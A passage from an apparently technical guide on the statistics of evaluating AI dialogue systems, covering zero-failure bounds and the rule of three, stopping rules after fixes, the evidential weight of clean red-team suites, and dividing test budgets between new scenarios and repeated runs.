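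One run of several hundred scenarios can therefore give a fairly stable average, but it says little about any single scenario. If Mei's dialogue fails in that run, the shop knows that the system can fail her request, but not whether it does so 10% or 90% of the time. The shop needs to run the same returns repeatedly before it can claim that "the new version handles returns that the old version got wrong".

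A change of a few points can be large when failures are rare. If a system fails 1% of the time on average, at most about 2% of the verdicts can change between two runs. With 100 scenarios, the typical change in the average is then at most 1.4 points, which is more than the failure rate itself. The same problem occurred at a higher failure rate in *FIGS*, where an 11-point change doubled DeepSeek's rate from 11% to 22%.

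The changes cancel only if they are independent. If a provider updates a hosted model between two runs, many scenarios may get worse together, and adding scenarios will not remove the shift. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the model names and the versions of their scaffolds, but they could not control which build of a model the provider ran. An average that hardly changes between runs may also be far from the true rate for real customers, because every run used the same scenarios.

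### What single-turn and coding tests can show about dialogues

The coding results are good evidence that a system alone can produce different outcomes across runs, even at temperature 0, without a simulated user or a language model as judge. They do not show how often the outcome of a customer-service dialogue would change, because coding tasks can involve long series of searches and edits and are scored by whether a program passes its tests. Coding tasks also lack a simulated user, which was the main source of differences between the *FIGS* dialogues.

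Single-turn tests are cheaper, and Larsen's results show that changing only the seed can turn a refusal into compliance. But single-turn tests miss failures that develop under pressure. In the main *FIGS* evaluation, the judge quoted the sentence that most clearly showed each failure. For sycophancy under the standard instructions, only 6% of these sentences were in the model's first reply. Some failures may have begun before the quoted sentence, so the share that started in the first reply could be higher. Even so, a test that stopped after the first reply would probably have missed most of the sycophancy failures.

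Laban and Hayashi's comparison suggests that single-turn tests also understate how much results vary when a user explains a request gradually. The difference depends on the task and the model, so no fixed correction can convert a single-turn figure into one for dialogues.

Testers can measure the variation in their own system by running some scenarios twice. If 25 of 100 verdicts change, the estimate for D is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 33%. This is precise enough to show whether the system's results change about as often as those on the chat tasks in *AgentPersonaBench*, where more than a fifth changed, or almost never.

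## How many dialogues are needed to rule out a rare failure

Suppose a shop can accept one wrong refund in 1,000 dialogues, and its testers run 50 dialogues and see none. The standard error comes out as zero, so it doesn't show how high the failure rate could still be. The testers can instead calculate the *zero-failure bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible, at a stated confidence, with a test in which nothing failed. If the true rate were any higher, a test of this size with no failures would be surprising.

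### The zero-failure bound

The chance that n independent dialogues all succeed is (1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate. The 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 dialogues, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058. A system that failed in 5.8% of dialogues would pass all 50 in only one in 20 tests, and one with a higher failure rate would pass all 50 even less often.

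Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. Eypasch and colleagues advise using the rule only for more than 30 cases, and the table shows why.

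| Dialogues, none of which failed | Exact 95% bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 300% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 29,956 | 0.010% | 0.010% |

Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, applies the exact formula to an airline that had inspected only 2.5% of its fleet and found no corrosion. In a fleet of 200, that would be five aircraft. Five clean inspections are compatible with corrosion in up to 45% of aircraft, so they would be a poor reason to inspect less often.

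Fifty clean dialogues give only 64% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one dialogue in 50, because a system that fails once in 50 dialogues on average still has a 36% chance of a clean test. For 99% confidence, testers replace 0.05 with 0.01 in the formula, and the rule of three becomes 4.6/n.

The bound applies only to the population the testers sampled and to failures they could detect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before interpreting a result of zero adverse effects. In a dialogue test, a judge that misses failures makes the bound too low.

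Testers can also use (1 − p)^n to calculate how likely a planned test of n dialogues is to miss a failure that occurs with frequency p.

| Dialogues | Chance of missing a 1% failure | Chance of missing a 0.1% failure | Chance of missing a 0.01% failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 299 | 5% | 74% | 97% |
| 2,995 | Almost 0% | 5% | 74% |

The shop's 50 dialogues would therefore have had a 95% chance of containing no wrong refunds if the system made them at the highest rate the shop can accept. Even at ten times that rate, they would probably have contained none.

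### How far manual testing can go

Suppose one person can hold and check 40 dialogues in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes. At that pace, 50 dialogues take just over a day and 299 take seven and a half days. The 2,995 dialogues needed for a bound of 0.1% take 75 working days, or 15 weeks. A bound of 0.01% would take about three years, and the company would probably have replaced the system by then.

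*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) estimates that a person needs 15 minutes to read one short dialogue, score it on six scales and classify any failures. At $20 an hour, a set of 108 dialogues would take 27 hours and cost $540. With simulated users and a language model as judge, the same set took about 12 minutes and cost $0.17, not counting the tested system's replies.

At these rates, 2,995 dialogues would cost about $15,000 with a human evaluator and about $5 with the simulation. The human figure is an estimate that covers only reading the dialogues, which averaged 3.8 turns. Longer ones would take more time to read. In *ChatChecker*, Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné (2025) tested a goal-setting assistant whose dialogues had a median of 32 turns, compared with 14 in a standard collection of dialogues about everyday tasks.

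Manual testing is still a good way to discover kinds of failure that nobody expected. A careful reader may notice a problem that no written criterion covers, whereas an automated judge mostly looks for what its instructions describe. A random sample of fifty dialogues has at least a 95% chance of including any given kind of failure that occurs in 5.8% or more of dialogues.

Maiorano's test shows how such discoveries improve an automated test. The developers added troubleshooting goals for the simulated users after early runs revealed failures in diagnosing errors that did not fit the existing types. They also traced frequent generic replies to a fallback phrase written into the program, and reduced the share of such replies from 40% to 8%. At 40%, five dialogues would have had a 92% chance of including at least one such reply.

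Maiorano notes that developers rarely behave like confused customers when they test a system, because they know how it is supposed to work. People from outside the team may therefore find more failures in the same 50 dialogues.

When a tester notices a new kind of failure, the team can write a criterion for it and count how often it occurs in later dialogues. The team should exclude the dialogue that prompted the criterion when estimating the failure's rate, because that dialogue was certain to fail.

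### When one or two dialogues fail

If k of n dialogues fail, the 95% bound is the failure rate at which a test would have only a 5% chance of k or fewer failures. Testers find it by solving

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

for p, where the sum runs from i = 0 to k. With k = 0 this is the zero-failure formula. Scholz gives a spreadsheet function for the solution, BETAINV(0.95, k + 1, n − k). For large n and small p, the result is close to a fixed number divided by n.

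| Failures | Approximate bound | Exact bound for 50 dialogues | Exact bound for 2,995 dialogues | Dialogues needed for a bound of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 5.8% | 0.10% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 9.1% | 0.16% | About 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 12.1% | 0.21% | About 6,290 |

One failure in 50 dialogues is an observed rate of 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 9.1%. The figures in the last column hold only if the testers fixed the size of the test in advance. If they add dialogues only because the first 2,995 included a failure, a bad system gets a second chance to pass, and the real confidence falls below 95%.

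Some published tables have larger numbers. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* lists upper limits of 3.69, 5.57 and 7.22 for zero, one and two events, because its intervals are two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Testers who only need to know how high the rate could be can use the smaller numbers.

### Why fixing a failure does not reset the count

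Developers normally fix the failures that a test reveals. If they then drop each failed dialogue from the count, they will report zero failures however bad the system is. A report of 2,994 successes with no failures is therefore misleading if a failed dialogue was left out after the failure was fixed.

Starting again with the same test is better, but it still ignores the failure in the first attempt. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The software had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 4,603 demands without a failure would show this with 99% confidence. They point out that if engineers repeated the test often enough, the software would eventually pass even without any fixes.

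A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of getting through a test of 2,995 dialogues without a failure. If its developers restart the test after every failure and their fixes don't lower the failure rate, it has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts.

Littlewood and Wright propose counting the earlier failure and requiring a longer run without failures after the fix. With one failure, their reactor software needs about 6,635 demands in total. If it failed on demand 1,000, it would have to complete another 5,635 without a failure. If it failed on demand 2,033, about 4,600 would remain, as many as in the original test. An early failure makes the next test longer than the first because it suggests that the software was worse than its developers thought.

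To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, testers need about 4,740 dialogues in total if exactly one fails. If that failure comes at dialogue 500, they would need about 4,240 more dialogues without a failure after the fix.

This rule is strict because a fix may not work, or may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit on how much worse a new fault can make the software. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure. The rule would be too strict if the fix removed the fault that caused the failure and changed nothing else.

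This problem is worse for language models because developers often fix a failure by adding a sentence to the system's instructions, which the model uses in every dialogue. The change can affect dialogues unrelated to the original failure, so the earlier successes are weaker evidence about the new version. A cautious team could require at least 2,995 dialogues without a failure on the new version, and more if Littlewood and Wright's rule gives a higher number.

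Even a perfect fix may barely change the failure rate. If a system fails 0.1% of the time because of 100 equally common faults, removing one lowers the rate only to 0.099%. In practice the more common faults tend to appear first, so later fixes usually help less. Littlewood and Strigini show this for a military-style command and control program whose developers fixed each failure as it occurred. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the program's expected running time before the next failure rose 3.7-fold, but the total testing time rose almost 12-fold.

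The failure rate after a repair is therefore a separate measurement. Ray and Thakkar (2026), discussing safety-critical software in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, point out that a single failing input proves that failure is possible but does not show how often it will happen.

### What a clean safety test proves

AI developers often report that a model produced no harmful replies to a set of dangerous requests. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence such results provide for eight widely used test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. The calculations use only the suites' sizes and assumed harm rates, not results from running them on a model. They apply equally to dialogues.

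AdvBench, a suite of 520 harmful requests, has a 59.4% chance of missing harm that occurs in 0.1% of replies. The largest of the eight suites has a 12.2% chance of missing it. If harm occurs in 1% of replies, AdvBench has only a 0.5% chance of missing it, and seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep that chance below 5%. If none of the AdvBench replies are harmful, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is 0.57%, or one in 174.

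Kaur also measures how much a clean result should change somebody's mind, using a *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one half as high, because developers often claim to have halved the rate of harm. For 520 clean replies, the ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 = 0.594 / 0.771 = 0.77

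A ratio of 1 would mean the result is no evidence either way. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the higher one a 44% chance afterwards. If the rates are instead 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the chance of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%.

Kaur concludes that above a certain harm rate, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true of the sizes of the two likelihood ratios, but it is easy to misread, because a single failure can also favour the lower rate. Testers would expect about five harmful replies in 520 at a rate of 1% and about three at 0.5%, so seeing just one favours 0.5%. If the lower rate is half the higher, the two results favour opposite conclusions, with the clean one stronger, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

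### When the required test becomes too large

To reduce the odds of the higher rate to a fraction τ of what they were, a clean test needs approximately

n = −ln(τ) / (p × (1 − r))

prompts, where p is the higher rate and r is the lower rate as a share of it. With r = 0.5, halving the odds takes 1,386 prompts if p is 0.1%, and 138,629 if p is 0.001%. Kaur assumes that nobody can afford more than 100,000 independent prompts. The lowest harm rate for which a clean test can then halve the odds is about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. The target of one legal dispute in 250,000 dialogues, from the company budget earlier, is well below this.

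Halving the odds is also a weak standard. Kaur derives a stricter one from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and both rates seem equally likely before the test, the test must reduce the odds to one hundredth. That takes 9,204 clean prompts for a failure rate of 0.1%, and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%, which would use nearly the whole budget.

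Some tests have already reached this size. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) allowed up to 100,000 evaluations for each combination of model and question template, and took the majority of several answers as the result. With eight answers per vote, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had no failures on five of the templates. If the evaluations were independent, its failure rate on each of these templates is below about 0.003%, with 95% confidence. Showing "five nines" reliability (99.999%, or a failure rate of 0.001%) with the same confidence would take about three times as many evaluations.

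The limit of 100,000 dialogues rests on an assumption about cost that simulation may have made outdated. At Maiorano's prices, the simulated users and judge would cost about $160 for 100,000 short dialogues and about $16,000 for ten million. The system's own replies could cost much more, but a large company could probably still afford them. Ten million independent dialogues would lower Kaur's limit to about one in seven million. Writing that many independent scenarios that match real use, and judging the dialogues accurately, would be harder than paying for them.

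Kaur's limit also applies only to tests in which harm occurs at its usual rate. If testers had a hypothetical method that provoked harm from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attempt would be as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Testers would need a model already known to be unsafe to measure the 90% figure. Even so, targeted sampling can make it possible to study rare failures with far fewer dialogues.

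### When prompts are not independent

These figures all assume that each prompt is an independent trial, but suites often include many variants of the same request. If a model refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculates that with 25 variants of each request and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, a suite gives only as much information as independent prompts numbering about 29% of its size. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones, which would raise the bound from 0.57% to about 2% and the chance of missing a 0.1% harm rate from 59% to about 86%. Kaur calls this adjustment rough, but a clean result is always less informative when a model treats related prompts alike.

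Repeated runs of one scenario cause the same problem, and developers' published results of zero sometimes come from such runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one reported result from each of several developers. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at a single task. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, and allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on the challenge's difficulty. Readers cannot apply the rule of three to these totals as if each attempt were an independent trial. They also cannot calculate a bound from a reported "0%" if the developer doesn't give the number of trials.

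Kaur counts an expert's whole attempt to provoke a model as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because each message depends on the previous reply. For the same reason, 50 dialogues of ten turns count as 50 trials, not 500.

### How the choice of hypotheses changes the result

Kaur's likelihood ratio depends on which two rates the tester compares. In the table below, the higher rate is always 0.1%.

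| Lower rate | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.59 | 693 |
| 0.05% (Kaur's choice) | 0.77 | 1,386 |
| 0.09% | 0.95 | About 6,930 |

The same test looks almost worthless in the last row because no small test could distinguish 0.1% from 0.09%. The ratio of 0.77 therefore describes how well 520 prompts distinguish a rate of 0.1% from a rate of 0.05%. A company that only wants to know whether its rate is below 0.1% should use the zero-failure bound, which does not require a second rate. Kaur's main conclusion still holds, though, because even if the alternative is a model that never causes harm, the lowest rate that 100,000 prompts can test falls only by half, to about one in 144,000.

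Testers could avoid choosing two rates by starting with a *prior*, a distribution that describes how plausible they consider each possible failure rate before the test. But *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting results when nothing has failed. Suppose 50 dialogues have succeeded and testers want to know the probability that the next 50 will all succeed too. It is 50% with a prior that treats all failure rates as equally plausible, but 71% with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The paper recommends using real prior information instead, which for a dialogue system could be the failure rates of earlier versions.

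## Dividing the budget between new scenarios and repeated runs

A company that can afford 400 dialogues could run 400 scenarios once each, or 40 scenarios ten times each. If new scenarios cost nothing, the first plan gives a more precise estimate of the average failure rate. If scenarios are expensive to write, writing fewer and running each several times can be better. Some measures, such as pass^k, require repeated runs in any case.

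### The two variances

The *variance* of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean. In a test with repeated runs, the variance of the outcomes has two parts. *Between-scenario variance* is the spread in the true failure probability across scenarios. *Within-scenario variance* is the spread in outcome between runs of the same scenario, averaged over all scenarios. If the system fails Mei's scenario 30% of the time, her scenario contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to that average.

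For n randomly chosen scenarios with K runs each, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of the average result as follows:

variance of the average = (between-scenario variance + within-scenario variance / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this. More runs per scenario reduce only the second term, but more scenarios reduce both.

The system that fails 10% of the time on every scenario has a between-scenario variance of 0 and a within-scenario variance of 0.09, so a repeated run is as informative as a new scenario. For the system that always fails on 10% of scenarios and never on the rest, the between-scenario variance is 0.09 and the within-scenario variance is 0, so a second run of any scenario adds no information.

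Miller considers a case between these extremes, in which the scenarios' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The between-scenario variance is then 1/12 and the within-scenario variance is 1/6. The table applies these figures to a test of 100 scenarios. The last column shows the error if the testers use the same number of dialogues for new scenarios instead of repeated runs.

| Runs per scenario | Variance compared with one run | Standard error, 100 scenarios | Standard error, all new scenarios |
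|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 67% | 4.1 points | 3.5 points |
| 4 | 50% | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 6 | 44% | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Unlimited | 33% | 2.9 points | Approaches 0 |

A second run cuts the variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

If the total number of dialogues is fixed at N, there are N/K scenarios, and the formula becomes

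variance of the average = (K × between-scenario variance + within-scenario variance) / N

For a fixed total number of runs, running each scenario once gives the smallest standard error whenever scenarios differ in difficulty. In Miller's example, running 400 scenarios once each gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Running 40 scenarios ten times each gives 5 points, the same as running 100 scenarios once each.

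Unlimited repeats divide the variance by 1 + within/between, which is 3 in Miller's example. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured this factor in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* by giving 99 programming problems to 16 models, with two versions of the instructions and five runs of each. Among the 14 models with comparable settings, the median factor was 1.34, so even unlimited repeats would shorten a typical confidence interval by only 14%. On average, about 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs, which left little variation to average out. Most models ran at a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably increase the factor.

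Lowering the temperature can make repeated runs more consistent without reducing the error. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets the same half of the questions right on every run. The within-scenario variance disappears, but the between-scenario variance triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run therefore has the same error as before, and repeats can no longer reduce it.

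### When scenarios cost money

Somebody usually has to write each scenario, check that it is realistic and work out the correct ending. Suppose a scenario costs c_s and a run costs c_r. A budget of B then pays for n = B / (c_s + K × c_r) scenarios, and the variance of the average is

(between + within / K) × (c_s + K × c_r) / B

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, two of which do not depend on K. The other two are K × between × c_r, which grows with K, and within × c_s / K, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. That happens at

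K = sqrt((c_s / c_r) × (within / between))

If a scenario costs $50, a run costs $0.50 and the within-scenario variance is twice the between-scenario variance, as in Miller's first example, the best K is sqrt(100 × 2), or about 14. The table shows what $5,000 buys at these prices.

| Runs per scenario | Scenarios | Dialogues | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 5.0 points |
| 4 | 96 | 384 | 3.6 points |
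| 14 | 87 | 1,218 | 3.3 points |
| 30 | 76 | 2,280 | 3.4 points |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 4.1 points |

Using 7 or 28 runs per scenario instead of the optimal 14 would raise the error by only 2% to 3%. But running each scenario only once would raise it by about 50%, because 13 more runs of a scenario cost only $6.50.

However, if a language model writes the scenarios, each costs about as much as a run, and the variances are unchanged, one run and two runs per scenario are equally good. In general, a second run per scenario makes the average more precise for the same budget only if the product under the square root is greater than 2. For the programming problems, where Zhou and colleagues put the ratio of the variances at about 0.3, a new problem would have to cost about seven times as much as a run before a second run was worthwhile.

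Reusing scenarios also spreads the cost of writing them. If a company tests ten versions of its system on the same set, each version accounts for a tenth of that cost. In the example above, the cost per scenario falls from $50 to $5 for each version, and the best K falls from 14 to between 4 and 5.

### When repeated runs are necessary anyway

Judging a single scenario takes many runs. If half of ten runs of Mei's request fail, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 16 percentage points. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails on her request less than 10% of the time, the shop needs 29 runs without a failure.

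Pass^k requires at least k runs of each scenario. Estimating the within-scenario variance also requires repeated runs, at least two for some scenarios, because with only one run per scenario we can estimate only the sum of the within-scenario and between-scenario variances.

Repeats are also the only way to reduce the error when the test already includes every scenario that matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving knowledge test whose questions are public. The results don't need to generalise to other questions, so the between-scenario variance adds no error, and the variance of the average is the within-scenario variance divided by n × K. Few companies can list all their customers' requests in this way.

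### Thirty scenarios run 100 times each

Suppose testers run 30 randomly chosen scenarios 100 times each, and none of the 3,000 dialogues fails. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the average failure rate for those 30 scenarios only.

For scenarios that always fail, the test contains only 30 independent trials, so the zero-failure bound is

1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

The result is therefore compatible with a system that always fails on 9.5% of the scenarios it has not seen. Thirty single dialogues would have given the same bound, so the other 2,970 did not lower it. For example, if 9% of customers have lost their receipt and the system mishandles all of them, there is a 6% chance that no such customer is among the 30.

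Repeated runs help detect intermittent failures. A scenario that fails 3% of the time has a 97% chance of passing once, but only a 5% chance of passing 100 times in a row. If 30 scenarios each pass all 100 runs, that is good evidence that no more than about 10% of scenarios fail at least 3% of the time. If each scenario were run only once, 30 passes could not rule out that every scenario fails that often.

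If 3,000 different scenarios were each run once, the 0.1% bound would apply to the whole population. If that many scenarios are too expensive, running 300 of them ten times each would lower the bound on the share of scenarios that always fail from 9.5% to 1%.

### Why published recommendations differ

Researchers have recommended anything from one run to 100, partly because they measured different kinds of error. In *VitaBench*, Meituan's LongCat Team (2025) chose four runs for its simulated conversations about deliveries, restaurants and travel. The team did 32 runs, drew smaller groups from them and compared each group's average with the average of all 32. The mean squared error was 77.5% lower for groups of four than for single runs.

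Arithmetic alone predicts almost exactly this figure for any system. An average of four runs has a quarter of the variance of one run, a reduction of 75%. Because the four runs are also among the 32, the expected reduction rises to 77.4%. The comparison used the same tasks throughout, so it leaves out between-scenario variance. It suggests that four runs will give a steadier score on those tasks, but it cannot show whether four runs per task are better than one run on four times as many tasks.

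In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) also reran a fixed set. Their simulated users work with a coding assistant on 16 scenarios, once in a neutral manner and once in an irritable one, which makes 32 combinations. Over five runs, the assistant's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, yet half of the combinations passed the automatic checks in some runs and failed them in others. The small deviation, which Podivilov and colleagues take as a sign that their compact test is stable, suggests that the same 32 combinations would give a similar score again, but a different 32 might not.

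*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal, recommends two conversations with each of 100 personas. Belli and colleagues write that they believe two or more runs per persona are enough and refer to a forthcoming study of stability, so the number is based on their judgement for now. Clinicians check every persona, which makes personas expensive compared with simulated conversations, so the cost formula might favour more than two runs. But 200 conversations without a failure would still be compatible with a chatbot that always fails with 3% of such users, compared with 1.5% if each conversation had a different persona.

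Repeats can also waste much of a budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways of dividing the same number of model calls on multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times led to 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan based on a pilot study. Under that plan, new questions came first, followed by different wordings of the instructions once the questions ran out, so some of its advantage came from the wordings. But if repeats add no information, asking each question three times gives a third as many useful results and √3 (about 1.7) times the error, which is within Messing's range.

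*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that 5 to 10 responses per item are often too few, and that as many as 100 can help even if the total number of responses stays the same. Its simulations compare two models that are meant to match human ratings, for example of how toxic a comment is. People disagree about such comments, so testers need an accurate estimate of opinion on each one. With only a few ratings, chance puts both models at some distance from the human average, which hides the difference between them.

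The best way to divide the budget depends on how testers score the models. When Homan and colleagues counted the comments on which each model came closer to the human average, adding comments helped more than adding ratings. Their argument for many responses doesn't apply when testers average pass-or-fail verdicts, because that average is unbiased even with one run per scenario.

Comparisons between two models also favour more repeats. Questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, so much of the between-question variance cancels when both answer the same questions. Wang found that the variation between repeated answers was then usually larger than the remaining variation between questions.

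Even for a single average, the best number of runs depends on the test, because the ratio of the two variances differs between tests. The table gives approximate ratios for four tests and the best K for each at two prices.

| Test | Within / between | Best K if a scenario costs 10 runs | Best K if a scenario costs 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming problems (Zhou and colleagues) | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
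| Chats in *AgentPersonaBench* | 1.2 | 3 | 11 |
| Coding assistant with simulated users (*AgentLens*) | 1.7 | 4 | 13 |
| Service conversations (*VitaBench*) | 2.5 | 5 | 16 |

Only the first ratio is a published estimate. The others are rough calculations from published results. For *AgentPersonaBench*, GPT-6 Sol's kappa of 0.46 in chat means that roughly 46% of the variance lies between tasks and 54% within them. The *VitaBench* ratio is based on OpenAI's o3 results on 100 tasks that combine several services. The model succeeded in 30% of runs overall. When each task was run four times, it succeeded at least once on 61% of tasks and all four times on 6%. If the tasks' success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, a ratio of about 2.5 reproduces all three results.

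The three tests with a conversation partner have much higher ratios than the programming problems. The two groups also differ in models, settings and difficulty, so the partner may not be the only reason. Still, following advice based on single answers could easily lead to too few runs for dialogues.

### More than two sources of variance

Besides the run and the scenario, other sources of variation can affect the results, such as the wording of the instructions or the model that plays the user. *Generalizability theory*, originally developed for tests of people, applies the same calculation to any number of sources. In a *generalizability study* (G-study), researchers vary each source in a pilot and estimate its variance. In a *decision study* (D-study), they use those estimates to predict the error of other designs before running them.

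Suppose testers run every one of n scenarios with each of U simulated-user models, K times per combination. The variance of the average is

user / U + scenario / n + (user × scenario) / (n × U) + run / (n × U × K)

where each name stands for the variance from that source, and "user × scenario" is the variance that arises because some simulated users make particular scenarios harder. The first term does not contain n or K, so neither more scenarios nor more runs can reduce it.

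*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the method with artificial data in which language models rate 120 requests written by learners of English. With one rating per request, real differences between the requests account for 0.74 of the variance in the ratings. Five runs with the same model and instructions raise this share only to 0.78, but four ratings from two models with two sets of instructions raise it to 0.88. Real systems could have quite different variances, so the pilot is necessary.

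In Messing's multiple-choice test, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average, and the wording of the instructions for less than 3%. The D-study's recommendation was therefore to add new questions first.

### A pilot to estimate both variances

A basic pilot needs only scenarios and runs:

1. Draw 50 to 100 scenarios at random from the population and run each two or three times, as Zhou and colleagues recommend, with the settings planned for the main test.
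2. For each scenario, calculate f, the share of its K runs that failed.
3. Calculate K / (K − 1) × f × (1 − f) for each scenario. The average of these is the within-scenario variance. With two runs, it equals half the share of scenarios whose verdict changed.
4. Calculate the variance of f across the scenarios, dividing by n − 1, and subtract the within-scenario variance divided by K. The result is the between-scenario variance.
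5. Put the ratio of the two variances and the two costs into the formula for the best K.

The subtraction in step 4 is necessary because chance makes the observed shares differ even if all scenarios are equally hard.

The results of the automatic checks in *AgentLens* can serve as an example, with its 32 combinations treated as separate scenarios.

| Runs passed out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
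|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of combinations | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 15 |

A combination that passed one or four of its five runs has a within-scenario variance of 5/4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.2, and one that passed two or three has a variance of 5/4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.3. There are seven of the first kind and nine of the second. The other 16 passed every run or none, so their variance is zero, and the average is (7 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.3) / 32 = 0.128. The variance of the 32 observed pass shares is 0.100. Subtracting 0.128 / 5 leaves a between-scenario variance of 0.074, so the ratio of within-scenario to between-scenario variance is about 1.7. If a new scenario cost 20 times as much as a run, the best number of runs per scenario, K, would be sqrt(20 × 1.7), or about 6.

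In the same data, the assistant passed 72.5% of its runs. The standard error of this pass rate depends on what it is used to estimate. For these 32 combinations, it is sqrt(0.128 / 160), or 2.8 points. For other scenarios, it is sqrt(0.100 / 32), or 5.6 points, which is probably too low because the 32 combinations contain only 16 different tasks.

A pilot of this size gives only a rough estimate of the within/between ratio. When Zhou and colleagues estimated the factor 1 + within/between from two or three runs of 50 problems, their estimates were typically off by 0.18 to 0.27, although the ratio itself was only about 0.3. A rough estimate is usually good enough to choose K, because a ratio that is four times too high only doubles the recommended number of runs.

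The method is unreliable when failures are rare. If a system fails 1% of the time, a pilot of 100 scenarios with two runs each will contain about two failures, too few to show whether they are concentrated in particular scenarios. An estimated between-scenario variance of zero or less in such a pilot is not evidence that all scenarios are equally safe. Unless new scenarios are very expensive, the cautious choice when failures are rare is to run as many different scenarios as possible once each, repeat only those that fail, and leave the repeats out of the average.

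## Calculating the uncertainty of the result

Testers need to report a failure rate with a range of true rates that fit the data. The textbook formula for this range works badly when the test is small or failures are rare. It also usually gives a range that is far too narrow when testers run the same scenarios several times and count every run as independent evidence.

### Intervals for independent dialogues

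Suppose 2 of 100 independent dialogues fail. The standard error is sqrt(0.02 × 0.98 / 100) = 0.014, so the textbook interval runs from −0.7% to 4.7%. This interval uses the *normal approximation*, which assumes that estimates scatter around the true rate in a bell curve. With 100 dialogues, the lower limit is negative whenever one, two or three fail. The upper limit is also too low, which matters more to a company that wants to know how often its system could fail.

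The formula goes wrong because it calculates the standard error from the observed rate of 2%. If the true rate were 7%, results would scatter much more widely. The *Wilson interval* corrects this by including every true rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, calculated from p itself. At a true rate of 7% the standard error is 2.55 points, and 1.96 times that is 5 points, exactly the distance from 7% to the observed 2%. The upper limit is therefore 7%. In general, for an observed rate p̂ in n dialogues and with z = 1.96,

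centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × sqrt(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

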